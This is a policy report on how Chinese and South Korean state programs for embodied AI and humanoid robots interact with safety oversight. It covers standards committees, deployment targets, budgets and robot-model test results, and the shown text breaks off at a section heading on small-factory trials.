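# National robotics programs for embodied AI and their effect on safety oversight

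## What are embodied AI and safety oversight?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Chinese policy documents use the term "embodied" AI (具身), while Korean and Japanese ones use "physical AI". *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "embodied AI" for systems in which learned perception, reasoning and action form a closed loop with the surroundings, so remote-controlled robots and robots that replay a fixed program do not qualify.

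Safety oversight consists of the laws, standards, tests, inspections and accident reports that someone other than a robot's maker uses to check that the robot is safe. Governments in China, South Korea, Japan and elsewhere now pay firms to build embodied AI and have published target dates for putting it to work. These governments are also responsible for safety oversight.

### The caged arm and the learned robot

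An ordinary factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor that repeats a programmed path. A fence keeps people out, and a switch stops the arm if someone opens the gate. People can predict what the arm will do by reading the program, measuring its reach and watching one cycle. Most robots in Chinese factories are still fixed and do a single job, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The report counts 12,800 humanoids in China for 2025, compared with an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots. But the proportion is shifting, and a Chinese ministry official expected more than 100,000 humanoids for 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*.

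Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

In each control cycle, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction, and the robot's readings of its own body, such as its joint angles. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) represents these three inputs as an observation *o* and the model as π(*A* | *o*), a rule that gives the probability of each possible output *A* for that observation. The output is an "action chunk", a short sequence of future movements. The robot's conventional control system then works out and applies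 the joint movements that bring the hand to each position, as *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing such models, describes. The cycle repeats with new images. Models produce chunks partly because large ones can run only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second. However, a robot that carries out a whole chunk ends up acting on slightly old images.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that controls a humanoid robot from feet to fingers. When told to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelf and sets it down, without anyone programming the individual steps.

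This flexibility also means nobody can list the robot's behaviour in advance. The inputs include every arrangement of people, objects and light that a camera might see, and every way of wording a request. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a panel of safety and robotics engineers, concludes that it is not feasible to list every scenario in such settings. An inspector cannot work out the robot's behaviour by examining the model either, because that behaviour is encoded in learned numbers, typically several billion of them.

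A robot model that scores well in one test setting can fail in a slightly different one. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. According to Kadam and Parsa, the models OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in more than 90% of standard LIBERO tasks but in none after testers moved the objects slightly. A later model, π0.5, still succeeded in 38% of one group of tasks after the same change. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) changed seven conditions one at a time. On one group of tasks, a tuned version of OpenVLA scored 99% when they reworded the instruction and 25% when they changed the robot's starting pose. The 99% is weak evidence that the model understood the new wording, because many of these models largely ignore the instruction.

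Newer systems do better, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a related type of model that predicts future images along with actions. It scores 98% on the standard tasks and 96% from a changed starting pose, but about 61% when the camera moves and 58% when the layout changes. These figures measure whether a simulated arm finished its task, so they don't directly measure injuries. But they do give an assessor reason to expect that a robot that passes in one warehouse may behave differently in the next.

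The definition is also becoming outdated. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two Google models from October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. An engineer could in principle read that code, but the model writes it on the spot, so the arm may move before anyone has read it.

### What governments pay for

Industrial policy is state action to build up a chosen industry. Governments use six main instruments to support robotics, and each funds something slightly different.

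| Instrument | What the state does | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Refunds part of a firm's research or project costs | Spending on development |
| State fund | Invests public money in firms | Prospects of growth |
| Purchase subsidy | Pays part of the buyer's price | Units sold |
| Procurement | Buys robots for public bodies | Meeting the buyer's specification at an acceptable price |
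| Order to state firms | Tells firms it owns to open sites or install robots | Filling the quota on time |
| Demonstration project | Pays for or hosts an early installation | A visible working example |

The conditions attached to a subsidy can change what it rewards. Shanghai's Minhang district refunds up to 30% of a firm's research spending on core robot parts, capped at 30 million yuan, but only for products the firm has brought to market, so the grant rewards sales as much as research (Minhang economic commission, *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施*, 2026). MERICS also records discounts for buyers of humanoid robots in some places, and a national venture fund that covers robotics among other technologies.

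A deployment target is a published number of robots or sites to be reached by a stated date. Governments often combine these targets with orders to state firms. A Chinese scheme of June 2026 requires local governments and state-owned firms to test and deploy humanoids within the year (Tian, 2026, *From dance to factory floor*). The full notice, carried by the news site 凤凰网 in *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), requires each central state firm to pick at least ten sites.

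The Beijing Municipal Government posted a reporting form for the scheme, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, with a column for the number of robots in place by November 2026. Its sample entry is a plan for ten robots that plug test connectors into battery packs. The technical targets are a success rate of at least 99%, a position error within half a millimetre and no more than 15 seconds per connection. The project is meant to protect workers by having robots handle plugs that carry several hundred volts, but none of the technical targets concerns the risk that the robot itself poses to people nearby.

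None of the instruments in the table directly rewards safety, but governments can attach safety conditions to any of them. A grant can require a safety certificate, and a public buyer can refuse robots that lack one. Whether governments attach such conditions matters at least as much as how much they spend.

### The chain of oversight

The European Union has the most explicit chain of safety oversight, and similar parts exist elsewhere. Its Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transitional phase, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from the German accident insurers (DGUV).

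Legislators set the legal duties, and makers bear most of the cost. According to EU-OSHA's summary, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, the regulation sets mandatory health and safety requirements for manufacturers. Under the EU's market surveillance law (EUR-Lex, 2024 version), anyone who has a product made and markets it under their own name counts as a manufacturer. A European firm that puts its brand on a humanoid built to order in China therefore takes on the manufacturer's duties.

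**A standard** describes how to meet requirements. A mandatory standard is legally binding, while a voluntary one binds only through contracts, customers or a law that refers to it. Most machine safety standards in Europe are voluntary, but makers have a strong reason to follow them. Under the "presumption of conformity" rules in the Machinery Regulation (also on EUR-Lex), authorities presume that a machine built to a recognised standard meets the requirements which that standard covers. Committees write the standards, and companies pay for much of the expert time, so firms that can spare staff have more influence. According to a European Parliament summary, the European Commission can exceptionally issue its own specifications if the committees stall. China's industry ministry has gone further by setting up a standards committee for humanoids itself.

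An **assessor** checks that a product meets its requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. DG GROW (2024), the Commission's industry department, explains that the maker may do this alone for most products of low or medium risk, while others need a third party. In the EU that third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products before sale and that decides whether to issue the certificate. The maker pays the notified body's fees, which iTeh Standards says the regulation calls for keeping proportionate for small firms. Because this payment creates a conflict of interest, public authorities check the notified bodies' competence and supervise them. The CE mark on the finished machine is the manufacturer's own declaration, so it doesn't prove that a third party has assessed the machine.

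**An inspector** checks machines once they are on sale or in use. Public authorities examine products already on sale by reviewing the paperwork and sometimes testing the machine in a laboratory. Labour inspectors visit workplaces and can order a dangerous machine shut down, though the employer is responsible for how people and machines share the space. Taxpayers usually fund inspections, but in Germany accident insurers funded by employers also send inspectors.

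**Accident reports** help regulators revise safety rules. Employers do the work of filing them, and a public authority decides how to use them. In the EU, they help determine which kinds of machine go on the list for the strictest assessment, a decision that draws on accident data for at least the preceding four years. A machine that reached factories in 2025 does not have four years of data, so accident reports are least useful for regulating the newest robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, finds few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks specific to humanoids and calls for standardised incident reporting.

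Some governments deliberately loosen oversight through regulatory sandboxes, which temporarily exempt firms from rules, with conditions attached. Sandboxes serve industrial policy because firms can deploy robots sooner, and they can also serve oversight if the conditions require firms to hand over their data.

### Two questions about one robot

Suppose a humanoid is carrying a box down a warehouse aisle while a worker kneels at a shelf.

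Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to a hazard or fault. The safety function here, meaning the protective action the control system performs, is stopping the robot when a person comes too near. If the distance sensor fails or a cable breaks just as the robot reaches a worker, the control system in a sound design detects the fault and stops the robot anyway. A safety function's performance level, graded from a to e, limits its probability of dangerous failure per hour, and e is the strictest.

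A caged robot arm is simple to stop because its brakes lock when the power goes. A two-legged humanoid is usually dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only through constant active control, and it may fall when its power is cut. If a humanoid is carrying a box beside a kneeling worker, an emergency stop that cuts its power could cause both the robot and the box to fall.

A robot can create a hazard even when every sensor and motor works perfectly. Told to clear the aisle quickly, it might keep its permitted distance from the worker but leave the box on the edge of the shelf above, or in front of the fire door. Nothing has failed, so no safety function is triggered. The problem is how the AI carried out the instruction. This is a question of alignment, which Feng and colleagues define as coherence between a system's behaviour and human intent. They point out that an instruction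 with no harmful words can still lead to a hazardous action, since a filter that checks language does not check weight, reach or surroundings.

Functional safety and alignment need different remedies. Engineers improve functional safety with duplicate sensors, fault detection and parts whose failure rates they know. Alignment depends on how developers train the model, how widely they test it and which tasks they allow it to do. A robot needs both, because a well-trained model cannot stop for a worker whom a failed sensor did not detect, and a working emergency stop does not move a box that the robot has left in front of a fire door.

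In practice, embodied AI and safety oversight are starting to overlap. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a learned model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear, which is the job of a safety function. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from long experience with relays, but they have no comparable record of how often this model would overlook someone kneeling in poor light. Google presents the feature as one of several safety layers, alongside traditional physical measures.

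### When the promoter writes the rules

Each step of safety oversight relies on someone who can refuse approval without harming their own interests. A June 2026 notice from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the commission that oversees state-owned firms shows how industrial policy can affect that. The ministry also runs the committee on humanoid standards, and the notice encourages participating firms to take part in it. The firm that hosts the robots, or a third party it hires, writes the test procedure and sets the pass mark. Regions and firms with good results get preference in later policies, standards and projects. The notice also calls for collision detection, force limits, emergency braking and a "black box" recorder, and directs officials to consult the responsible regulator where a site falls under special safety supervision.

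When a state sets the deployment target for robots and also writes the safety rules, the ministry in charge has reasons to be strict. A few bad injuries could discredit the industry it is building, and it can withhold funding from unsafe machines. But it also has to meet the target by a published date, and each robot that fails a test leaves it further behind, which could create pressure to loosen the safety checks.

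## What does China promote, and what rules is it writing?

In June 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) told local governments and state firms to have humanoid robots doing routine work by the end of the year. On 2 December it began consulting the public on whether to write nine mandatory standards for humanoids, which would take about 18 months. The robots are therefore due to start work long before binding rules specific to them could be ready. Until then, China's general laws on product quality and workplace safety apply to them.

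### From a speech to a five-year plan

Embodied AI entered the top level of national policy in March 2025, when Premier Li Qiang listed it with quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G as an industry of the future in the government work report, his annual speech to the legislature on the government's plans. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee included it in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) as one of several technologies that should become new sources of growth. Neither document set a target number of robots, but both matter because ministries and provinces draw up their own funds and targets to match.

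The largest sum connected with this push is the nearly 1 trillion yuan (about 150 billion US dollars) that the government expects a new venture capital guidance fund to attract, mostly from local governments and private capital. A guidance fund invests some state money to draw in other investors. Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, announced the fund in March 2025 and said it will run for 20 years. Robot firms compete for this money with firms in quantum technology, hydrogen storage and the rest of AI.

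Local subsidies are far smaller but go directly to robot firms. Shanghai's Minhang district refunds up to 30% of research spending, but a firm must spend 100 million yuan to collect the maximum of 30 million. A start-up that spends 10 million gets at most 3 million back, so the scheme gives the most to firms that already have money.

China's robotics industry as a whole is big enough for officials to care about its growth. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robotics companies above the official size threshold earned more than 300 billion yuan in 2025 and 165.5 billion in the first half of 2026, up 24.5% on a year earlier. Those figures cover all robots, and humanoids are still a small part of the total.

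### The June 2026 campaign

MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central government's firms, issued their joint notice on 9 June 2026. By the end of the year they wanted key humanoid products in regular deployment in representative settings, more than 100 high-value uses, and the capacity to deploy 10,000 units. Tian reported that participants had to submit plans by the end of June and progress reports by the end of November. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) lists the participants as ten key provinces and cities plus the central state firms. There are about a hundred of these firms, and each must pick at least ten sites, so they alone should open about a thousand sites.

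Tian describes the 10,000 figure as support for deploying that many units by year-end, while Gasgoo describes it as capacity for deployment on that scale. A province can build capacity by preparing sites, training staff and signing up suppliers, with far fewer robots at work. Officials who need to report success in December have a reason to prefer the capacity reading.

The campaign is also meant to collect data. Gasgoo reports that the industry has less than a hundredth of the real-world robot data it needs to build models that cope with unfamiliar situations, and that no single company can afford to close the gap alone. The state therefore spreads the cost by putting robots into many workplaces and recording their camera, touch and movement data. According to the same article, many robots that move fluidly in the laboratory fail much more often on real production lines, where the light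 changes and floors are uneven. For safety, this means that some people at these sites work near robots that were placed there partly because their models are not yet good enough. Engineers can manage the risk with fences, low speeds and a person at the controls, but how well they do so depends largely on the host firm, which sets its own pass mark.

Shao Hao, who runs the robotics laboratory at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that six months is not long, but a concentrated effort can help the industry settle sooner on workable engineering. This is the best argument for the deadline, and it is reasonable because firms learn little from robots that only dance on stage.

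The clearest sign of progress came on 19 October. Wei Wei, who directs MIIT's science and technology department, told a press conference that firms were testing and deploying embodied AI products in more than 300 priority scenarios, including warehouses, restaurants, shops and homes, Zhang reported. This number cannot be compared directly with the target of 100 uses, because it includes scenarios where a robot is only on trial, while the target covers only uses of proven high value. Wei also did not say how many robots were in regular work, the figure needed to judge the 10,000-unit goal.

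### How many humanoids does China make?

A second estimate for 2025, which covers the whole world, supports the scale of the MERICS count of 12,800 humanoids in China. *中国ヒューマノイドロボット産業の最新動向* (2026), a report from the Shanghai office of Japan's Aichi Prefecture, puts shipments that year at about 13,000, most of them from Chinese makers. Only three firms, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, shipped more than 1,000 each, and all three are Chinese.

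The official figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. Alongside the forecast of more than 100,000 units for the year, Wei said in October that production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June. Zhang's report of the briefing does not specify whether the 40,000 is a running total or the output of six months. Wei gave it together with a running total of more than 400 models, which suggests that it is also cumulative. AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), a software-compiled news digest, treats it as the output of the first half alone.

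The forecast is more plausible if makers built all 40,000 robots in the first half of 2026, because they would then need to build about 60,000 in the second half, 50% more than in the first. If 40,000 is a running total, about 13,000 of those robots date from 2025, so makers built at most about 27,000 in the first half and would need to build about 73,000 in the second, nearly three times as many. Either way, meeting the forecast would mean building roughly eight times as many robots in 2026 as in 2025. The campaign's goal is 10,000 units, so even if it succeeds fully, it would account for only a tenth of the year's expected production. Makers also sell humanoids to laboratories, universities and event organisers, so production is a poor guide to how many robots work beside people.

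In November 2025 the NDRC, China's planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, which Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called a rare official expression of concern. The agency counted more than 150 makers, many with near-identical products. MIIT counted over 140 makers and more than 330 models at the end of 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). eWeek's *China Warns Humanoid Robot Firms Over Product Duplication* reports that the NDRC also planned to support core technologies, consolidate resources across the country and bring humanoids into real-life use sooner. Makers kept launching new models after the warning, and the total passed 400 by the middle of 2026.

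A shake-out among robot makers would have mixed effects on safety. A few large makers are easier to inspect than 150 small ones, and they can afford specialists. But a maker under price pressure may spend less on sensors and testing, and when a maker goes bankrupt, its customers may have nobody to repair their robots or update the software.

### A standards committee with makers as deputy chairs

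MIIT set up its humanoid standards committee, MIIT/TC8, at the end of 2025. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) described a proposed roster of 65 people. By late December it had grown to 76, according to the *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. The chair, Xie Shaofeng, works for the ministry. Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, two of the five deputy chairs, run or co-founded robot makers. Two others come from state-backed innovation centres that are also companies.

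Of the 76 members, 40 work for companies. Some of these companies, such as the grid operator China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Chery and the online retailer JD.com, are customers, so they want robots that work and don't hurt their staff. Another 14 members come from universities, and most of the rest from research institutes. One member works at an institute under the Ministry of Emergency Management, which is responsible for workplace safety. No member comes from a trade union, an accident insurer, a hospital, a care home or the market regulator.

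The committee published its plan, the "standards system", on 28 February 2026. The plan divides the field into six parts: common foundations, computing and the robot's "brain", limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 institutes, firms and users took part, and the committee released a first list of 52 standards alongside the plan, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. The plan only sets out which standards people intend to write, so it doesn't require makers to do anything.

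Six months later MIIT drafted a wider guideline. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them. The draft includes grades of robot capability, unique identifiers and assessments of social impact. The 100-standard goal is much like a deployment target. A committee can reach it with standards for plugs, data formats and vocabulary, which are quicker to agree on than limits on how hard a falling robot may hit a person.

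The documents differ greatly in legal force, as the table shows.

| Date (2026) | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Standards system from the MIIT committee | A plan of work; binds nobody |
| 25 August | Draft guideline: at least 100 key standards by 2028 | Comments closed on 23 September; on 19 October MIIT still planned to release the final text |
| 15 October | Six national standards on technical requirements and simulation | Approved; voluntary; apply from 1 April 2027 |
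| 16 November | Five industry standards on capability, components and training | In force; voluntary |
| 30 November | Science ministry's ethics guidelines for robot research | Issued; guidance |
| 2 December | Nine mandatory national standards | Proposed; MIIT is consulting on whether to start |

### What do the finished standards measure?

Most of the standards China has finished help buyers judge how capable a robot is. MIIT's five November standards cover intelligence evaluation, key components and robot training, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). They were an early product of the new committee, and none of the three subjects is safety.

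The six national standards come from an older committee for robots in general. *首批人形机器人技术国标立项*, a report by the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, explains that a machinery institute in Beijing coordinated the work, UBTech led the part on handling objects, and the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the part on movement. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives many of the thresholds, from an interview with E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre:

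- The robot must update its reading of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds.
- It must be able to walk steadily at 1 metre per second on flat ground without a load.
- With one arm, it must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object, and 85% for soft or fragile ones.
- Near people, its recommended top speed is 0.5 metres per second, about half a normal strolling pace.

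The last of these is a useful safety limit, since a slower robot hits less hard and has more time to stop. But it works only if the robot detects the person, and many humanoids rely on a learned model to do that. The grasping thresholds set a minimum for usefulness and would make a poor safety rule. A robot that passes could still fail with one rigid object in ten, which is tolerable for a parcel on a conveyor belt but not for a pan of hot water. E Lei describes the figures as a minimum that the drafters reached after repeated discussion with large firms, start-ups and users.

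Chinese officials and makers are open about the commercial purpose of such standards. When MIIT proposed a standard for humanoids in electricity substations in June 2026, the stated reason was that a lack of standards was holding back large-scale use. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026) reports that humanoids could reach the roughly 30% of substation inspection points that wheeled robots cannot. *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026) reports that Vice-Minister Ke Jixin, at the committee's July meeting, asked for standards that drive technical progress, support large-scale use and strengthen safety. These aims can support each other. A grid operator will not buy robots it cannot compare, and a published speed limit gives its safety staff a requirement to hold suppliers to.

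### Does any standard cover the model's decisions?

Several standards address decisions, but they measure whether the robot understands its task. One of the six national standards covers "decision and planning", the stage at which a learned model turns what the robot sees and hears into a plan. It requires the robot to extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy. The drafters said they found no comparable standard abroad to adopt. The threshold gives testers something to measure at a stage that most machine standards don't cover. However, a robot can understand the instruction and the room perfectly and still choose an unsafe action, such as putting a box in front of a fire door.

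On 13 August 2026, drafters began work on seven national standards for testing humanoids, including one for decision planning, at a meeting in Wuhan that Unitree, Xiaomi and other makers attended, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Preparation of national standards for a series of test methods*. The national standard with the 95% threshold could therefore apply from April 2027 before China has an agreed national method for testing robots against it in a real room. One of the six standards describes a simulated test environment where different firms can run the same scenes under the same rules. This makes robots easier to compare, but the results are weaker evidence of how a robot will perform in a particular warehouse.

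A separate national AI committee is working on guidance for embodied models. SESEC's 2026 list includes a document on the trustworthiness of embodied AI, which is at the drafting stage, and another on how to evaluate it. The list shows a third project, on grading how intelligent an embodied system is, as cancelled. The Z in the project numbers marks them as guidance documents, which have less force than ordinary voluntary standards.

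Of the Chinese texts, the science ministry's guidelines of 30 November come closest to addressing how a learned model behaves. Under the guidelines, developers of intelligent robots should build in ways for a person to intervene, take control, and suspend, adjust or end what the robot is doing, Xinhua reported. This would help with the box in front of the fire door if somebody is watching. The guidelines cover research and development, and set principles without test values or penalties.

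### The nine proposed mandatory standards

A mandatory national standard would be a much bigger step than a certificate that helps humanoid makers sell their robots. Under China's Standardisation Law, nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard.

The proposal is at its earliest stage. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), dated 2 December, lists projects that have applied for approval and invites objections between 3 and 9 December. The public is commenting on whether work should start, and there are no finished rules yet. If the projects go ahead, each has an 18-month schedule, according to AiSeek, so the standards could be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. Makers would probably also get some time to adapt before the standards take effect.

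Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists the nine subjects: ethics, electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility (whether electrical interference can disrupt the robot or nearby devices), cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the whole machine. Rules on crushing, collisions and falls would naturally belong under mechanical safety. Electromagnetic compatibility matters more for a humanoid than for most appliances, because interference that briefly freezes a television could make a walking robot fall over.

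None of the nine is about how the learned model chooses actions. Data recording comes closest in practice. If every humanoid kept a protected record of its camera images, instructions and movements, investigators could find out after an accident whether a sensor failed or the model chose the wrong action. That would give regulators evidence they lack now, but only after someone had been hurt. The ethics standard covers algorithms, but its specific requirements are mostly about how robots treat the people who live with them.

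### The proposed ethics standard

The ethics standard is aimed at humanoids in close contact with people, such as those that care for children or older people, help in the home or serve the public. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) gives its main requirements. A robot would have to make clear that it is a robot whenever it is switched on. It would need a one-touch control to turn off its emotional mode, and the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would not be allowed to lead users into emotional dependence. Each robot would carry a unique, unalterable code so that responsibility can be traced. The data rules include informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encryption of biometric data, time limits on storage, and permanent erasure when the owner scraps the machine.

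Some of this extends China's existing rules for software. In July 2026 the government introduced regulations that require AI companion services to limit excessive use and detect emotional distress, according to Xinhua (2026). Humanoids raise further concerns because they can hug a lonely person, follow them around the house and see them undressed.

The disclosure rule should be easy to check, but its value depends on the form the disclosure takes. A light on the chest may be enough for a shop customer and mean nothing to a person with dementia. The emotional switch is harder to check because it assumes that emotional behaviour is a separate mode. That may be true of a robot with scripted smiles. But if a large language model generates the speech, warmth runs through its choice of words, and a button that disables the smile may leave most of the effect in place. Drafters will need a test for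 what "off" means, and the published summary doesn't include one.

The identifier looks like the most useful part for safety oversight. Regulators in any country struggle to count accidents when they cannot tell how many of a given robot exist or who made them. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that gives each humanoid an identity from manufacture to recycling, and MIIT's committee led work on it. But makers can replace a robot's model overnight with a software update, so a robot with the same identifier may behave quite differently from the one that assessors tested. Investigators would also need to know which version of the model was running, and the proposed standard on data recording would be a sensible place to require that.

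### Makers at the drafting table

Stan reports that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard. These three firms led world shipments in 2025, and two of them have deputy chairs on MIIT's committee.

There are good reasons to involve robot makers in writing standards. Few people outside these companies know how often a humanoid has to read its joints to stay upright, or what happens to a 50-kilogram machine when its power goes out. Without that knowledge, standards can be impossible to meet or can require the wrong thing, such as an emergency stop that makes the robot collapse onto somebody. Committees in Europe depend on company experts too. The ethics proposal is some evidence against simple regulatory capture, because it would restrict a product that makers want to sell. Li Qingdu, who runs the humanoid maker DroidUp, told Hu (2026), in *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical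 Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*, that emotional companionship looks commercially promising but also carries risks and controversy in China.

But the companies have a lot at stake. Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange on 19 August 2026 and opened at 1,100 yuan a share, 629% above the issue price, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). The price fell within days but stayed high. A strict rule on robot falls that forced a redesign could cost such a firm far more than the staff time it spends on drafting standards. Large makers may also welcome some strict rules, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than the smallest of the 150 or so competitors. Companies could therefore push, out of self-interest, for weak limits on the risks that are expensive to fix and heavy paperwork on the rest.

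The committee's membership makes the first of these harder to spot. An engineer from a rival maker will notice a threshold that favours Unitree, but every maker has an interest in a lenient limit on impact force, and no union or accident insurer sits on the committee to object.

Under Chinese law, the industry ministry (MIIT) proposes mandatory standards and organises the drafting. The one outside check is the national Standardisation Administration, part of the market regulator, which decides whether to approve each project. The drafters must also publish the finished text for comment, which will give care homes, unions and injured workers' lawyers their first chance to see the limits on speed, force and falling that robot makers have proposed.

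## What does South Korea promote, and how does it check robots?

South Korea splits the promotion and regulation of robots among ministries, whereas in China one ministry both promotes humanoids and organises the drafting of their rules. South Korea's industry and science ministries pay for robots and run most of the certification schemes. The Ministry of Employment and Labor, which is not responsible for building the robot industry, decides what an employer must do before a robot works near people. In October 2026 the government relaxed safety rules to let the first 20 humanoids into factories, where they will work alongside people making chips, cars and other goods, according to 星島日報's *南韓放寬安全規例，批准首批20台人形機械人進入工廠測試* (2026). The government plans to buy far more than 20 robots in 2027.

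### What the money buys

The government budgeted about 0.9 trillion won for physical AI in 2026 and proposed 3.1 trillion won (about 2.3 billion US dollars) for 2027 (김, 2026, *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억*). The 3.1 trillion won was spread across several ministries, so the National Assembly decided on it program by program when it passed the overall 825 trillion won budget on 2 December (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The small-business ministry got the full 172.8 billion won it had requested for robot trials in small manufacturers (방, 2026, *중기부 "3대 메가프로젝트 소외 해결"...내년 예산 18.3조 국회 통과*). The industry ministry got 41 billion won for a new program to strengthen the robot industry (박, 2026, *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화*).

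The 3.1 trillion won total depends heavily on what officials count as physical AI. A week before the October briefing, 이데일리's *글로벌 1강 노리는 피지컬AI…AI 예산 중 5% 그쳐* (2026) put physical AI at under 5% of the state's AI budget. According to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, the science ministry's proposed 9.4 trillion won for AI in 2027 is 57% of the government's AI total. That implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won, and 3.1 trillion would be 19% of it. The two shares must use different definitions or different years. Some of the 3.1 trillion probably goes to projects that a stricter count would classify as manufacturing or computing, so the tripling is a poor guide to how many more robots will reach workplaces.

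The industry ministry's main program is Manufacturing AI Transformation, or M.AX. *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the program has a 2026 budget of 1.1 trillion won and that the government aims to support 500 AI factories by 2030. Officials want automation because the working-age population is shrinking. An AI factory may use AI to schedule production or spot defects without adding any robots, so 500 factories could mean many new robots or few. The government also wants a humanoid with human-level ability by 2030, which is even harder to check because a robot might walk as well as a person but be far worse at using its hands.

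The state plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, according to 전자신문's *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (2026). As the buyer, the state could make a safety certificate a condition of purchase.

Research money comes with performance targets. In June 2026 the science ministry began a two-year project worth 34 billion won with LG Electronics, the telecoms company KT, two universities and others. They are building a "world model", software that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change, and aim to raise robots' task success rate by at least 20 percentage points. 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 피지컬 AI 핵심기술 국산화 착수…2년간 340억원 투입* that the best gain known worldwide was 14.5 points. The partners will run four rounds of trials and retrain the models after each. Like China's grasping thresholds, the target measures usefulness more than safety.

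For the ports program, the oceans ministry plans to spend 25 billion won from 2027 to 2031 on cranes and vehicles that handle containers without workers stepping in, according to 김's October report. If no people are in the terminal, a machine's mistake would damage containers but not injure anyone. Parcel-sorting robots can't be kept apart from people in this way, because people will probably still handle some of the mail.

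### One trial, from the call to the sorting centre

Korea Post's machines sort standard-size boxes, but its workers still sort plastic-wrapped and odd-shaped parcels by hand. The science ministry wants robots to take over some of that work. According to 김 (2026), in *정부, 피지컬 AI 현장 투입 속도 낸다…물류·제조 실증 추진*, the ministry plans to give 26 billion won to two consortia of AI and data companies. Their robots must use a parcel's shape and volume to decide where to stack it, and grip plastic wrapping that changes shape when handled.

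According to the ministry's published schedule, its agency for promoting the IT industry, NIPA, will issue the call in March 2027, choose the consortia and sign agreements in April, and start work on site in May. That leaves roughly two months between the call and the start of work at the sorting centre. The first weeks on site may be spent on measuring and preparation, but the schedule leaves little time to deal with any problem an outside assessor finds.

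At the November briefing, officials said the test criteria were performance and usefulness on site, and that they want other workplaces to adopt the technology that passes. 김's accounts of the October and November briefings present safety as a reason to fund robots, which are meant to take over work that injures people. Neither account mentions a safety certificate or an independent test as a condition of funding, though the call could still add one in March.

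If a robot injures a sorter, the employer is the first to answer for it. Korea Post belongs to the science ministry, so the same ministry pays for the robots, oversees the agency that picks the suppliers and employs the people who will work beside them. This can encourage care, because an injury would embarrass the ministry as both funder and employer. But nobody involved in the decisions before the trial starts has an independent reason to say no. The labour ministry's inspectors do, but they normally arrive after a machine is running.

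### The small-factory trials

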